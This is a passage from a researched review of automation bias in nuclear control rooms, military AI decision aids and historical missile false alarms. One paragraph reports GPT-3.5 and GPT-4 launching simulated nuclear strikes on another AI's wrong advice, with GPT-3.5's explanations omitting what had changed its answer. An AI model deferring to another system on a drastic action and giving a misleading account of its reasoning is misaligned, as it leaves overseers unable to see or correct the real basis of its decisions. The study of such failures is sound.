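In total, the digital crews corrected 65 of 251 errors (about 26 percent) and the analog crews 40 of 128 (about 31 percent). Digital crews did much worse at correcting mistaken actions. Park and colleagues suggest that navigating and arranging screens interferes with correction. It may also be harder to see a colleague click the wrong item on a private workstation than reach for the wrong switch on a wall panel. Digital crews seemed better at correcting errors of information, but with so few errors the difference could be due to chance.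 The two groups worked at different plants, so the displays may not explain every difference.

These are the operators' own errors rather than the machine's, but they give a rough idea of how much correction goes on in a control room. If crews corrected a machine's errors at the same 26 percent rate, c in the earlier model would be 0.26, close to the 0.30 assumed for relaxed operators in the illustrations. The true figure could be higher, because questioning a machine is less awkward than questioning a supervisor, or lower, because the machine is usually right.

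Park and colleagues also had data from Idaho on people who worked alone on simpler simulators. Licensed operators corrected 15 of their 79 errors, or 19 percent, and students corrected 6 of 150. Full crews did not do much better than the lone operators, correcting 26 percent. The clearest difference was in gathering information, where lone operators corrected 1 of 12 errors and the Korean digital crews 15 of 27. The simulators were so different that the comparison is only suggestive, but the small overall improvement fits the finding that adding a second student to the flying game did not help much. Colleagues seem to help most when they can all see the same reading.

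### Automation that works and still distracts

The Idaho data include a direct comparison of automatic and manual control. Fifteen students and 15 operators started up a simplified reactor, Rancor, with automatic control, and many of them also did startups in which they moved the control rods or adjusted the feedwater by hand. Students were about four times as likely to make an error on steps that involved the automation. Operators were about 1.7 times as likely, but that difference was not statistically significant. The students' result was significant only by a looser standard than researchers normally use.

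The automation worked correctly, raising the reactor's power as instructed while the students were supposed to keep the core temperature below 399°C by opening bypass valves. Many students stopped watching the temperature.

Park and colleagues concluded that expertise may protect against the problem, but the errors they listed from the fully automatic startup give reason to doubt this. Six of the 15 operators caused the reactor to shut itself down, compared with three of the 15 students. Three of those six operators had checked the rising temperature too late. Operators may have had as much trouble in the manual startups, in which case automation was not to blame, but their experience did not prevent these shutdowns. Rancor also looks little like a real control room, so operators could use only part of what they knew.

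### A procedure aid that is sometimes wrong

The most direct test of a wrong automated aid in a simulated control room used students. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues describe two experiments from a facility that the US regulator uses to study control-room work. In one, 31 students with no nuclear experience followed an emergency procedure for a plant that had lost all AC power. At each step, the aid highlighted where to look and gave an assessment, and the student had to approve or reject that assessment. The experimenters told the students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect. It was wrong on 6 of the 45 steps.

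On steps that asked the students to check a single instrument, they gave the right answer about 94 percent of the time. Someone who approved everything would have scored 88 percent, because the aid was wrong on 2 of those 17 steps. Even if all the students' mistakes came from accepting the aid's errors, they rejected at least half of those errors. By the same reasoning, they rejected at least 73 percent of the unsafe proposals on steps where the aid proposed a rate for changing the reactor's power. Both rates are higher than the 35 percent of wrong prompts that Skitka's students resisted.

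Watkins and colleagues also report "automation dependence" of 94 percent for checking and 97 percent for power changes. Their formula for these tasks adds up the times students accepted correct advice and the times they rejected wrong advice, so it measures accuracy, and a high score doesn't indicate over-reliance.

The design made the aid's errors easy to find. A blue box marked either the exact instrument to check or the small area that contained it, and students could check the aid's proposed power changes against a single number, 50 megawatts per minute. They had no other demanding task. A nuclear operator who doubts a diagnosis seldom has such a simple check.

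The students performed poorly outside the highlighted steps. They also had to watch a group of 12 gauges, without help from the aid, and tap any that fell below 20 percent. They missed about 4 in 10 of these drops, although they rated their workload at only about 17 out of 100. Measurements of brain activity suggested low alertness. The students therefore neglected what the aid did not point to even though they had plenty of spare capacity, which is closer to Bainbridge's quiet night shift than to an overloaded operator.

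In one of the two scenarios, students who expected machines to be nearly perfect rejected fewer of the unsafe power changes. In the other, the relationship was weaker and not significant. The researchers calculated 180 correlations between attitudes and accuracy, and about nine would look significant by chance alone, so this finding needs to be replicated.

The companion experiment compared a machine that waits for approval with one that acts unless the person objects. Responses were faster on some tasks with the second machine, but participants felt more time pressure, and their trust did not differ between the two. Watkins and colleagues introduced wrong assessments only in the later experiment, so the comparison can't show which arrangement leads people to miss more of them, though that result would be more useful for a plant.

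Watkins and colleagues warn that the results on trust may not carry over to experienced operators. Earlier work at the facility found that students and former operators report similar workloads on simple procedural steps, but it did not compare how much they trust automation. A single session is also too short for people to develop the confidence that comes from years of using a reliable machine.

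### The newest AI aids

Other developers are building aids that diagnose faults and plan responses. Idaho National Laboratory, for example, has built several versions of a computerized support system that monitors the plant and recommends actions but leaves operators to take them. In 2020, Skraaning and colleagues were still asking how much of its logic operators would need to understand.

*Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares degrees of automation directly. People controlled the water and steam in a simulated steam generator, and the experiment varied how much of the work the machine did. Two arrangements worked best, one in which the machine acts with the person's consent and one with high automation. Yang and colleagues offer these as templates for upgrading plants. Their summary of the experiment mentions no trial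 in which the automation failed. If there was none, both sides of the lumberjack dispute would expect this result, since neither doubts that automation helps while it works.

The most ambitious design is NuHF-Claw, an aid that estimates how hard the operator is working and limits itself accordingly. Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *NuHF-Claw*, built it at Tsinghua University in Beijing for a simulator of a Chinese gas-cooled reactor. It works in stages:

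1. A neural network reads the plant's data and identifies the fault.
2. A second program finds the relevant procedure and maps each step onto the buttons and screens the operator would need.
3. A simulated operator, based on a psychological model of memory and attention, works through those steps to predict how long they will take and where a person might get confused.
4. A large language model estimates the chance of human error in the circumstances.
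5. A "safety gate" combines the estimates. If the risk is low, the aid may help with small matters such as finding the right screen. If the risk is high or the operator seems overloaded, it may only suggest actions, explain the risks and wait for approval.

In a trial, graduate students in nuclear science carried out shutdown procedures on the simulator. The paper gives their number as three in one place and six in another. Xiao and colleagues found that the aid's predicted times closely matched the students' recorded cursor movements and that its predicted workloads agreed with questionnaires. The trial did not test what people do when the aid's diagnosis or advice is wrong, and no licensed operators took part.

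Such a test would probably expose a weakness in the gate. The gate estimates how likely the operator is to make a mistake, and when that risk is high, it hands the decision to the operator. An overloaded operator must then also decide whether to approve a recommendation, when they are least likely to check it carefully. Requiring approval keeps the operator formally in charge, but under that much pressure they could easily approve a wrong recommendation, which is an error of commission.

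The gate also depends on the first stage. If the neural network misdiagnoses the fault, the aid will choose the wrong procedure and then calculate, perhaps accurately, how well the operator would carry it out. Xiao and colleagues present automatic diagnosis as a way to eliminate human diagnostic errors, but it also means that operators no longer have to form their own view of the fault before seeing the machine's. The redesigned diagnosis aid described earlier relied on that step as a safeguard.

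The language model can also take up to 150 seconds to produce an estimate, which is acceptable in a slow shutdown but too long in a fast accident. Xiao and colleagues list faster processing among their next steps.

The students in the trial circled each action on a paper card before taking it and crossed it off afterward. Xiao and colleagues credit the card with effectively eliminating skipped steps, but they ran no sessions without it, so it is unknown how many steps the students would have skipped otherwise.

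## Experiments on military and nuclear-crisis decisions

Reactor researchers can invite licensed crews to a simulator, but there seems to be no open laboratory that does the same for missile-warning crews. Most published experiments on military decisions are surveys. Participants look at a picture or read a scenario, get advice from a machine or a person, and decide what to do. Surveys can reach thousands of people, and random assignment lets researchers tell which kind of advice changed their decisions. But participants finish in minutes and face no consequences for being wrong.

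### Telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) conducted the largest of these surveys, published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024 as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They recruited 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia, Japan and France. Participants had to decide whether an airplane belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's.

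Participants first completed five practice rounds with no time limit and immediate feedback. In the ten real rounds that followed, they had 10 or 7 seconds to judge a partly hidden airplane. In most rounds, they then received advice from a supposed teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The survey described this adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested and trained. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep or change their answer after receiving it.

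Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall as people learned more about it. They based this on the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate their understanding of it. They scored each participant's background in AI from 0 to 1, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience, and estimated how often people changed their answers after AI advice. The estimate rose from 20 percent for people with no background to a peak of 25 percent, then fell to 16 percent for those with the most. They concluded that novices lean toward algorithm aversion, people with a little knowledge toward automation bias, and experts toward a balance.

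That curve is least well supported at the top. Only 25 of about 9,000 participants answered both questions about AI correctly, and three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on the background scale. The published coefficients give 16 percent only for a score of 1, which nobody reached. At the highest scores anyone achieved, the coefficients give about 19 percent, nearly the same as for novices.

How often people change their answers is also an ambiguous measure of automation bias, because it counts switches from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong. Horowitz and Kahn interpret a 20 percent switching rate among novices as aversion and a 16 percent rate among experts as balanced reliance, but the rate alone cannot distinguish the two. A separate analysis supports their view better. Among people who had done poorly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rather than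 introducing one rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as AI background increased.

Many participants had good reason to take advice. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing between two options, and a person who is guessing loses nothing by following a well-tested system. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who got every round right.

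People also relied on human advisers. They switched most often on the advice of the human analyst when advisers had been extensively tested, but more often on the advice of the algorithm when advisers were still in training. Some of what looks like trust in machines may therefore be trust in any adviser.

### Cadets and civilians

Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of the general public by arguing that there was no reason to expect military staff to identify airplanes differently. For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same survey to cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets to take it for a small amount of course credit, and 236 completed it. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

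Cadets and civilians did the same task, judging each airplane by the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and the shape of its tail. In each round, participants were randomly assigned to one of nine conditions. Eight covered every combination of adviser (AI or human), description (extensively tested or still in training) and accuracy (right or wrong). In the ninth, participants learned that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

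To measure errors, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the airplane against a guide. They sorted the results into four outcomes:

- Automation bias: the AI was wrong and the participant changed their answer to match it.
- Algorithm aversion: the AI was right and the participant did not follow it.
- Correct rejection: the AI was wrong and the participant did not follow it.
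- Correct use: the AI was right and the participant changed their answer to match it.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Automation bias | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Algorithm aversion | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row comes from a regression, a statistical model that also took account of age, sex, practice scores, and background and trust in AI. Its figures are about twice as high as the 3.9 and 9.0 percent because it used only the 870 rounds in which the AI's advice was wrong and the model had the data it needed. The number of rounds in the first row matches all the easier rounds in which an AI gave advice, including the roughly half in which the advice was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice. Dividing the cadets' 20 errors by half of 516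 gives about 8 percent, and dividing the civilians' 143 by half of 1,592 gives about 18 percent, close to the regression's estimates.

When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it less than half as often as civilians did. The difference was statistically significant, although it is based on only 20 errors by cadets.

The figures for algorithm aversion are much harder to interpret. They are also shares of all rounds, so the cadets' 44.4 percent amounts to nearly 90 percent of the rounds in which the AI was right. Cadets cannot have disagreed with the AI that often, because they answered 77 percent of practice rounds correctly without help. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer and the participant kept it.

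The AI gave cadets correct advice in about 258 of the easier rounds. If their first answers were as accurate as in practice, the advice contradicted them in only about 60 of those rounds. By this rough calculation, they rejected correct advice at most about 60 times, or in 12 percent of the 516 rounds. The real rounds had a time limit, so first answers were probably less accurate and the true maximum somewhat higher. Even so, most of the 229 cases of "aversion" probably involved no disagreement with the machine.

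Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin concluded that aversion was far more common than bias in both groups, and that whatever protected cadets from wrong advice had not made them more willing to accept correct advice. They acknowledged that their measure could not separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer. If it also counts agreement as aversion, it supports neither conclusion. It cannot show whether cadets, in resisting wrong advice, also rejected more correct advice, and a test of calibrated reliance needs to establish this.

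Agreement between a participant and the AI also affects the measure of automation bias. A participant who wrongly called an airplane hostile, and whose AI wrongly agreed, had no reason to change the answer. Cadets were more often right at first, so wrong advice probably contradicted them more often than it contradicted civilians. The gap between the two groups in resisting wrong advice may therefore be larger than the table shows.

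### Does training explain the gap?

Defense One reported the cadets' result under the headline *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026). Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin were more cautious, writing that training appeared to make appropriate use more likely but that they could not prove it.

West Point teaches cadets about AI, and its 2024–25 academic theme was "The Human and the Machine." But the experiment did not randomly assign participants to receive this teaching. One group was all cadets and the other had none, so any other difference between the groups could also have caused the gap.

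One such difference is skill at the task. Cadets got 77 percent of practice rounds right, while civilians got 52 percent, about what they would get by guessing. People who can identify an airplane themselves need advice less, however much they know about AI. The gap remained after the regression adjusted for practice scores, but those scores are a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment removes only part of its effect. With five rounds and two possible answers in each, someone who guesses every time will get at least three right half the time.

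The cadets also answered three years after the civilians, in 2025 rather than 2022, and by then chatbots had become familiar to students. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin argued that the average person's understanding of AI had not changed much and that identifying airplanes does not depend on it. But their civilians were university-educated and 25 or younger, a group that probably took up chatbots faster than most. The researchers also attributed some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI to those three years.

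Greater knowledge of AI does not appear to explain the cadets' advantage. In the regression, a person's background in AI had no significant effect on errors, and the gap between the groups persisted after adjusting for it. Horowitz and Kahn's earlier curve does not clearly predict the advantage either. The cadets' average background score was 0.41, and the fitted curve for the general public peaks at about 0.42, so the curve would place them among the people who relied on AI most. This comparison is loose because the cadets' score weights its components differently and the raw data peaked at a much lower score.

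Cadets changed their answers less often than civilians did, whether the advice came from AI or from human analysts, and they did so at nearly the same rate for both (6.5 percent for AI and 6.1 percent for human analysts). This looks more like confidence in their own judgment than a special understanding of AI. That confidence could come from military training, the academy's selection of applicants, or skill at the task.

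Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin also saw good calibration in how the cadets responded to the advisers' descriptions. Cadets switched 8.5 percent of the time for advisers with extensive testing and 4.6 percent for those still in training, while the civilians barely distinguished between them. Attention to testing is a good habit outside the experiment, but here the description was no guide to accuracy because the survey made both kinds of adviser wrong equally often. Cadets who trusted the "extensively tested" adviser more were relying on a label, much as a warning officer might trust an alert because the screen rates it "highest" confidence.

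The experiment measured only errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. It could not test whether people miss something when the AI is silent, because participants had no chance to reconsider in rounds without advice. This makes the result less applicable to reactor crews, who may overlook a fault when no alarm sounds. The limitation matters less for warning crews, whose most dangerous mistake would be to believe a false alert. However, an aid that is wrong half the time gives people little reason to become complacent, and the cadets first used it during the test.

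Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now." A stronger test would randomly assign cadets or serving staff to receive the training before or after the experiment.

### Soldiers who distrust the machine

Wrongly rejecting a machine's output can also be deadly. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their own system's correct identification of it. Israeli researchers have found signs of this kind of distrust among military personnel deciding whether to approve strikes.

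*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a close replica of an AI system that supports targeting decisions. Yahli Shereshevsky, who ran the research with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system. The difference was largest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

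This study has the largest military sample in the field, and its task resembles one that armed forces perform. It is good evidence that military personnel do not automatically prefer a machine's recommendation to a colleague's, but weaker evidence that they would catch a machine's mistakes, because the researchers compared approval rates for the two sources. Suppose a group, without examining the evidence, approved 60 percent of strikes proposed by people and 50 percent of those proposed by AI. The group would show algorithm aversion but still approve half of the AI's wrong targets.

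Giving participants more detail about the information behind a recommendation removed the difference between the human and AI sources. According to the paper's abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations also encouraged more thoughtful evaluation of the AI's recommendations. In the earlier error model, that should lower a, the share of correct advice that people reject, but it doesn't establish that c, the share of errors they catch, would rise. Explanations did little to protect the clinicians in 13 US states from a biased model, and an explanation that makes people more willing to approve an AI's targets could also make them approve more of its wrong ones.

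Accounts of real operations have suggested the opposite. Press reports described Israeli operators approving targets suggested by Lavender, an AI system used in Gaza, in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide are probably wrong, and attribute the system's use to the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. If they are right, the important decision was how much error commanders chose to tolerate, which an experiment on individual operators would not test.

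The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices* describes realistic simulations in which participants decided whether to use lethal force. The results suggested that some people give an AI aid's data no weight at all, although most researchers assume that people will at least consider it.

These findings do not show that military personnel are generally immune to automation bias. The Israeli participants had to decide whether to kill people based on the AI's information, which gave them an obvious reason to hesitate. A warning officer judges whether missiles are in flight, and someone else decides how to respond. People may accept a machine's answer to a factual question more readily than its recommendation to attack, even when the answer eventually leads to an attack.

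### What officers say they trust

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about what would make them trust a military AI. These colleges teach the senior officers from whom the services choose their generals and admirals. Nearly 100 gave usable responses, according to Lushenko's summary in Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, which describes them as a convenience sample that does not represent the US military.

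Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, a method that varies many features of something at once to find out how much each one matters. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the Army uses in a large war against a powerful adversary. The descriptions randomly varied nine features:

- where the technology operates (on the ground, in the air or in space);
- its purpose;
- its precision;
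- how autonomous it is;
- how many civilians it kills;
- how many US soldiers it saves;
- how much it contributes to the mission;
- who regulates it;
- which other countries use it.

The officers rated their trust in each from 1 to 5, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect on officers' trust. Trust was 0.31 lower, or about 1.2 points on the original five-point scale, at the highest number of deaths than at the lowest. Raising precision from the lowest level to the highest increased trust by 0.11. Trust averaged 0.68 for systems that shared control between machine and person and 0.59 for fully autonomous systems. Officers also trusted manual operation less than shared control. International regulation increased trust, but whether China or Russia had the same technology made no difference.

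The preference for shared control is encouraging for advocates of human-machine teaming, since officers who distrust a system may refuse to use it. But Lushenko's survey did not test whether shared control helps people catch more errors, because the officers never received advice from an AI. People also do not always act on the views they state. In the earlier flight simulations, nearly all the pilots broke a rule about engine fires that they themselves endorsed.

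Lushenko presents the survey as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, such as those in a crisis. But the scenarios describe technology an army uses in combat, and they do not mention a leader or staff using AI to interpret an adversary's intentions. Officers might judge a warning system by very different standards, since a warning display does not directly cause civilian casualties or save lives.

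Lushenko repeated the survey in November 2023 with nearly 500 students training to become officers at universities across the United States. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, especially ones that contributed a great deal to the mission. The West Point result may therefore not apply to young officers in general, though people who report more trust in AI may not be more likely to follow its wrong advice.

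### A simulated nuclear crisis

The experiment that most closely resembles a false nuclear warning comes from an undergraduate thesis. Tao's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI-nuclear integration*, describes giving 113 people five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. Each crisis came with 25 early-warning indicators, and participants had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance that North Korea would launch and decide whether to strike first.

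Tao divided the participants into three groups. One group saw only the indicators. The other two also received a risk assessment that supposedly came from a language model trained on military data. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched, so they could judge how accurate they and the AI had been. The AI's assessments were reliable in all four crises for one of the groups that received them, but badly overestimated the risk in one crisis for the other.

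In the fifth crisis, which was the test, the indicators did not suggest a high risk, but the AI put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67 percent and recommended a preemptive strike.

| Group | Launched a strike in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% |
| AI reliable in the first four crises | 31.4% |
| AI wrong in one of the first four | 9.1% |

The percentages match 3 of 34 people, 11 of 35 and 4 of 44. The difference between the first two groups is statistically significant, but it amounts to about eight people.

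Participants in this experiment made errors of commission after only four good experiences with the machine. The cadets and civilians who identified airplanes had no such history with their aid, which may be one reason they followed it less. Tao's AI used only the 25 indicators that participants could also see, so its agreement with them would have added little, and its disagreement should have prompted them to recheck the data. A participant might reasonably have thought that a specialized model could interpret the indicators better than they could. Launching nuclear weapons on that basis was still drastic, since the AI estimated a one-in-three chance that no attack was coming.

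Tao concluded that seeing an AI fail "inoculated" participants against automation bias, and recommended simulated failures in training. The result resembles the Berlin experiment, in which engineering students who had seen their aid miss faults in training watched it more closely afterward. However, users who have seen a machine fail in one of four crises have reason to think it less reliable, so ignoring it may be sensible. Operators of a real warning system, by contrast, would know that the failure had been staged and that the system was usually right.

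The experiment also did not test the opposite mistake, ignoring a correct warning. The AI was wrong in the fifth and last crisis, so even a warning crew that dismissed every alert would have scored perfectly. Tao would have needed another group whose AI gave a correct warning in that crisis to find out whether seeing a failure teaches people to judge the machine or merely to distrust it.

Tao also acknowledged that no group received the same assessment from a human expert. Horowitz and Kahn's participants were at least as willing to follow a well-tested human analyst as a well-tested algorithm. Tao's participants might have launched as often on an intelligence officer's recommendation, in which case the problem would be deference to experts rather than automation bias. The danger for a country deciding whether to put AI into its warning system would be similar, but the remedies might differ.

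Tao also gave the survey to two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, running each one ten times in each condition. Without AI advice in the fifth crisis, neither ever launched. With advice from an AI that had been reliable, GPT-3.5 launched in 90 percent of runs and GPT-4 in 40 percent. In five of GPT-3.5's nine launches, its explanation described the indicators as high-risk and did not mention the AI's advice, so an officer reading it would not have learned what had changed the model's answer.

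Both models are several generations old and ten runs is a small sample, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The experiment does show how one program can pass on another's error while appearing to confirm it independently. Tao recommended that militaries train different AI aids on different data and keep each from seeing the others' output, the same principle as dual phenomenology in missile warning.

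It is unclear whether automation bias would be stronger or weaker in a real crisis. Tao suggests that people might check more carefully when millions of lives are at stake, and that senior officials may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. But real operators would be under more stress, and their systems might combine thousands of indicators that nobody could review in the time available. They could also have years of good experience with the machine, whereas Tao's participants went through only four crises. Of those participants, 68 percent reported no significant relevant expertise.

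Participants also faced a different decision from the one warning crews make, because Tao asked them to act as the person who orders a strike. A warning officer's false report would still have to pass through several other people.

### Warning and launch crews

No published experiment appears to have tested automation bias among serving missile-warning or launch crews, though militaries may have done such research in secret. The public research on nuclear decisions uses other participants, most of whom would never work at a warning console.

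In 2021, Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt put people in a virtual-reality nuclear crisis called the Nuclear Biscuit. Princeton University describes the participants as its students and policy professionals from Washington. According to Princeton's announcement of a seminar on the work, the results cast doubt on the assumption that a US president facing an incoming strike would weigh the options rationally. The experiment studied the pressure on a president and did not test machine advice.

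Recent work on AI and nuclear command is still mostly theoretical. *Devil on the Shoulder*, a June 2026 conference paper, argues that AI advice could push nuclear decision-makers toward escalation by speeding up decisions and making uncertain situations look certain. It relies on behavioral theory and on reported uses of AI in Gaza and Ukraine. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026), a European Leadership Network workshop report, is part of a project on how new technologies affect decisions about nuclear weapons, which Pogrebna and Paul call a neglected area of nuclear risk.

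The available experiments are more relevant to warning crews than to launch crews, who do not judge alerts. The nearest equivalent for launch crews would be a test of whether they notice when a computer wrongly accepts a code. A warning officer's work resembles the airplane task because both involve identifying something from limited data within seconds or minutes. But the correct answer in the airplane task is visible on the screen, while a warning officer may have to decide before conclusive evidence arrives.

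Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin point out that the problem may also come from an organization's procedures. If these required staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warranted, a careful officer who followed them would make the same error as a biased one. They suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory.

Researchers could partly test warning crews without making anyone believe that a real attack was under way. They could run simulated exercises with both false alerts and real ones, giving some crews an AI assessment and others only the sensor data. They could then compare how often each group reported an attack that was not happening and how often it dismissed one that was. Crews in an exercise expect an attack, so they would probably report too many, but this would affect both groups, and the difference between them would still show the AI's effect.

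## Accidents and false alarms

Serving warning crews have faced several false alarms caused by equipment faults, but no published experiment has tested them. Crews in Colorado, Nebraska and Washington have seen false attack warnings on their screens and had minutes to decide whether to believe them. Air defense crews and reactor operators have had accidents that also depended on whether they believed their equipment, and in some of those the equipment was right.

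### The US false alarms of 1979 and 1980

NORAD, the US-Canadian command in Colorado, analyzed data from all the missile-warning sensors and sent its results to the other command posts, including the Pentagon's and that of Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and some of the radars also sent their data directly to each post. When something looked threatening, the duty officers conferred. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), two senators' account of their investigation, described three levels of conference. The first evaluated the data, the second brought in senior officers such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the third, which nobody had yet convened, would include the president.

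On November 9, 1979, U.S. warning screens showed an all-out Soviet attack. Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary, described that night in a memoir quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). William Odom, a military aide, called and woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, and said about 250 missiles were on their way. In a second call, Odom raised the figure to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from phoning Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

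The computers were displaying a test scenario designed to resemble an attack, so nothing in the pattern showed that it was a test. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, points out that it appeared at four command posts at once, which made a local glitch seem unlikely. But the four screens agreed only because the same computers fed them all. According to Wright, relations with the Soviet Union were calm enough that staff were skeptical from the start, and the radar sites reported no attack.

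Accounts differ on the false alarm of November 9, 1979. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission*, sent to reassure NATO allies, says the data were identified as false in less than six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight. The telegram also says that no strategic nuclear unit moved toward a higher alert, but Wright describes missile crews on heightened alert and bomber crews going to their planes. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, places the call to Brzezinski in June 1980 instead.

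The cause is also uncertain. Press reports, based on Pentagon briefings, blamed a staff member for loading the wrong exercise tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because test software had somehow passed its simulated attack to the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure. According to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors, the Air Force then spent $16 million on a separate test center. The center kept test data away from the live computers but did not explain how the data had got through.

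The next serious alarm began at 2:26 a.m. on June 3, 1980, when SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC's staff called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, and the duty controller ordered the bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. After that, the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched missiles.

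Hart and Goldwater found that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. Staff said they doubted the data because the sensors had detected nothing, the sequence did not look like any plausible attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. NORAD recreated the fault on June 6 while looking for its cause, and SAC sent its crews to the aircraft again.

Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent integrated circuit. NORAD constantly sent the other posts a message to show that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The faulty circuit changed some of the zeros to 2s at random. NORAD's staff could not see what they were sending.

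The crews who judged the data showed no sign of automation bias, but they had two kinds of help that a future crew might lack. SAC could compare NORAD's figures with data straight from the satellites, and the random 2s in NORAD's figures did not look like a convincing attack. The November simulation would have looked convincing.

SAC's first response still followed the machine because its standing orders told the duty officer to alert the bombers on any indication of an attack. Even an officer with perfect judgment would have done the same under those orders. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin warned that this can happen when procedures build in too much trust. Hart and Goldwater thought the alert was prudent because bombers on the ground have only minutes to escape, and starting their engines does not commit anyone to war. SAC nevertheless changed the order so that, under most conditions, the officer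 would first compare NORAD's figures with data directly from the sensors. NORAD added a display of its outgoing messages and stopped using blank attack warnings to test its communication lines. These changes made the system easier to monitor and did not require artificial intelligence.

Two smaller alarms came from sensors that had detected something real. In October 1979, a radar on the West Coast reported "with high confidence" a submarine missile that would land off Oregon, according to Odom (1979) in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*. Procedure called for a more urgent conference that would have included Brzezinski and the defense secretary, and the duty officers considered calling one. The radar had detected a piece of a rocket falling out of orbit. In March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and the projected path of one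 included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, Odom (1980) told Brzezinski in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*.

Officials disagreed about how dangerous the false alarms had been. Hart and Goldwater judged that the system as a whole had worked, because people had correctly evaluated the machine's false information. Defense Secretary Harold Brown assured Carter that "human safeguards" left no chance of an irreversible mistake. GAO reported in 1981 that the false messages had nearly caused an international crisis, and testified four years later that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions." Sagan objected to Brown's optimism, arguing that the same fault could have coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. His objection is strong because the crews doubted the warnings in November partly because the international situation was calm,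 and in a crisis the same officers would have had good reason to take the same screens more seriously.

Hart and Goldwater also worried that crews could miss a real attack. They noticed an air of confusion after the crews had recognized the data as false, while everyone searched for its source, and asked whether the crews could have handled a real attack that arrived just afterward. A crew that has just dismissed false reports of 200 missiles might well dismiss the next report too.

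### Petrov's five missiles

On September 26, 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a command center near Moscow when a new satellite system reported one missile launched from the United States, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a malfunction. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

In interviews many years later, Petrov said he had expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He also knew the system was new and did not fully trust it. Ground radars had not confirmed a launch, although at first it was too early for them to detect one. He put the odds that the alarm was real at about even when he decided.

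Petrov's best argument was that a real attack would involve more missiles, so it depended on the false warning showing only a few. The November 1979 simulation showed 2,200. An officer who reasoned as Petrov did, before radar could check the warning, would have had much less reason to doubt it.

The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) probably overstates Petrov's role in saying that only a doubting officer stopped the Soviet Union from launching a retaliatory strike. Petrov could report an attack but could not order a response, and his report would have gone to senior commanders who had their own sources. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that the Soviet Union would never have decided to use nuclear weapons based on a single warning system. But Russia has an interest in saying so, and nobody can know what a nervous leadership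 would have done that autumn. Relations were far worse than in 1979, and the leaders would have had only minutes to wait for radar data.

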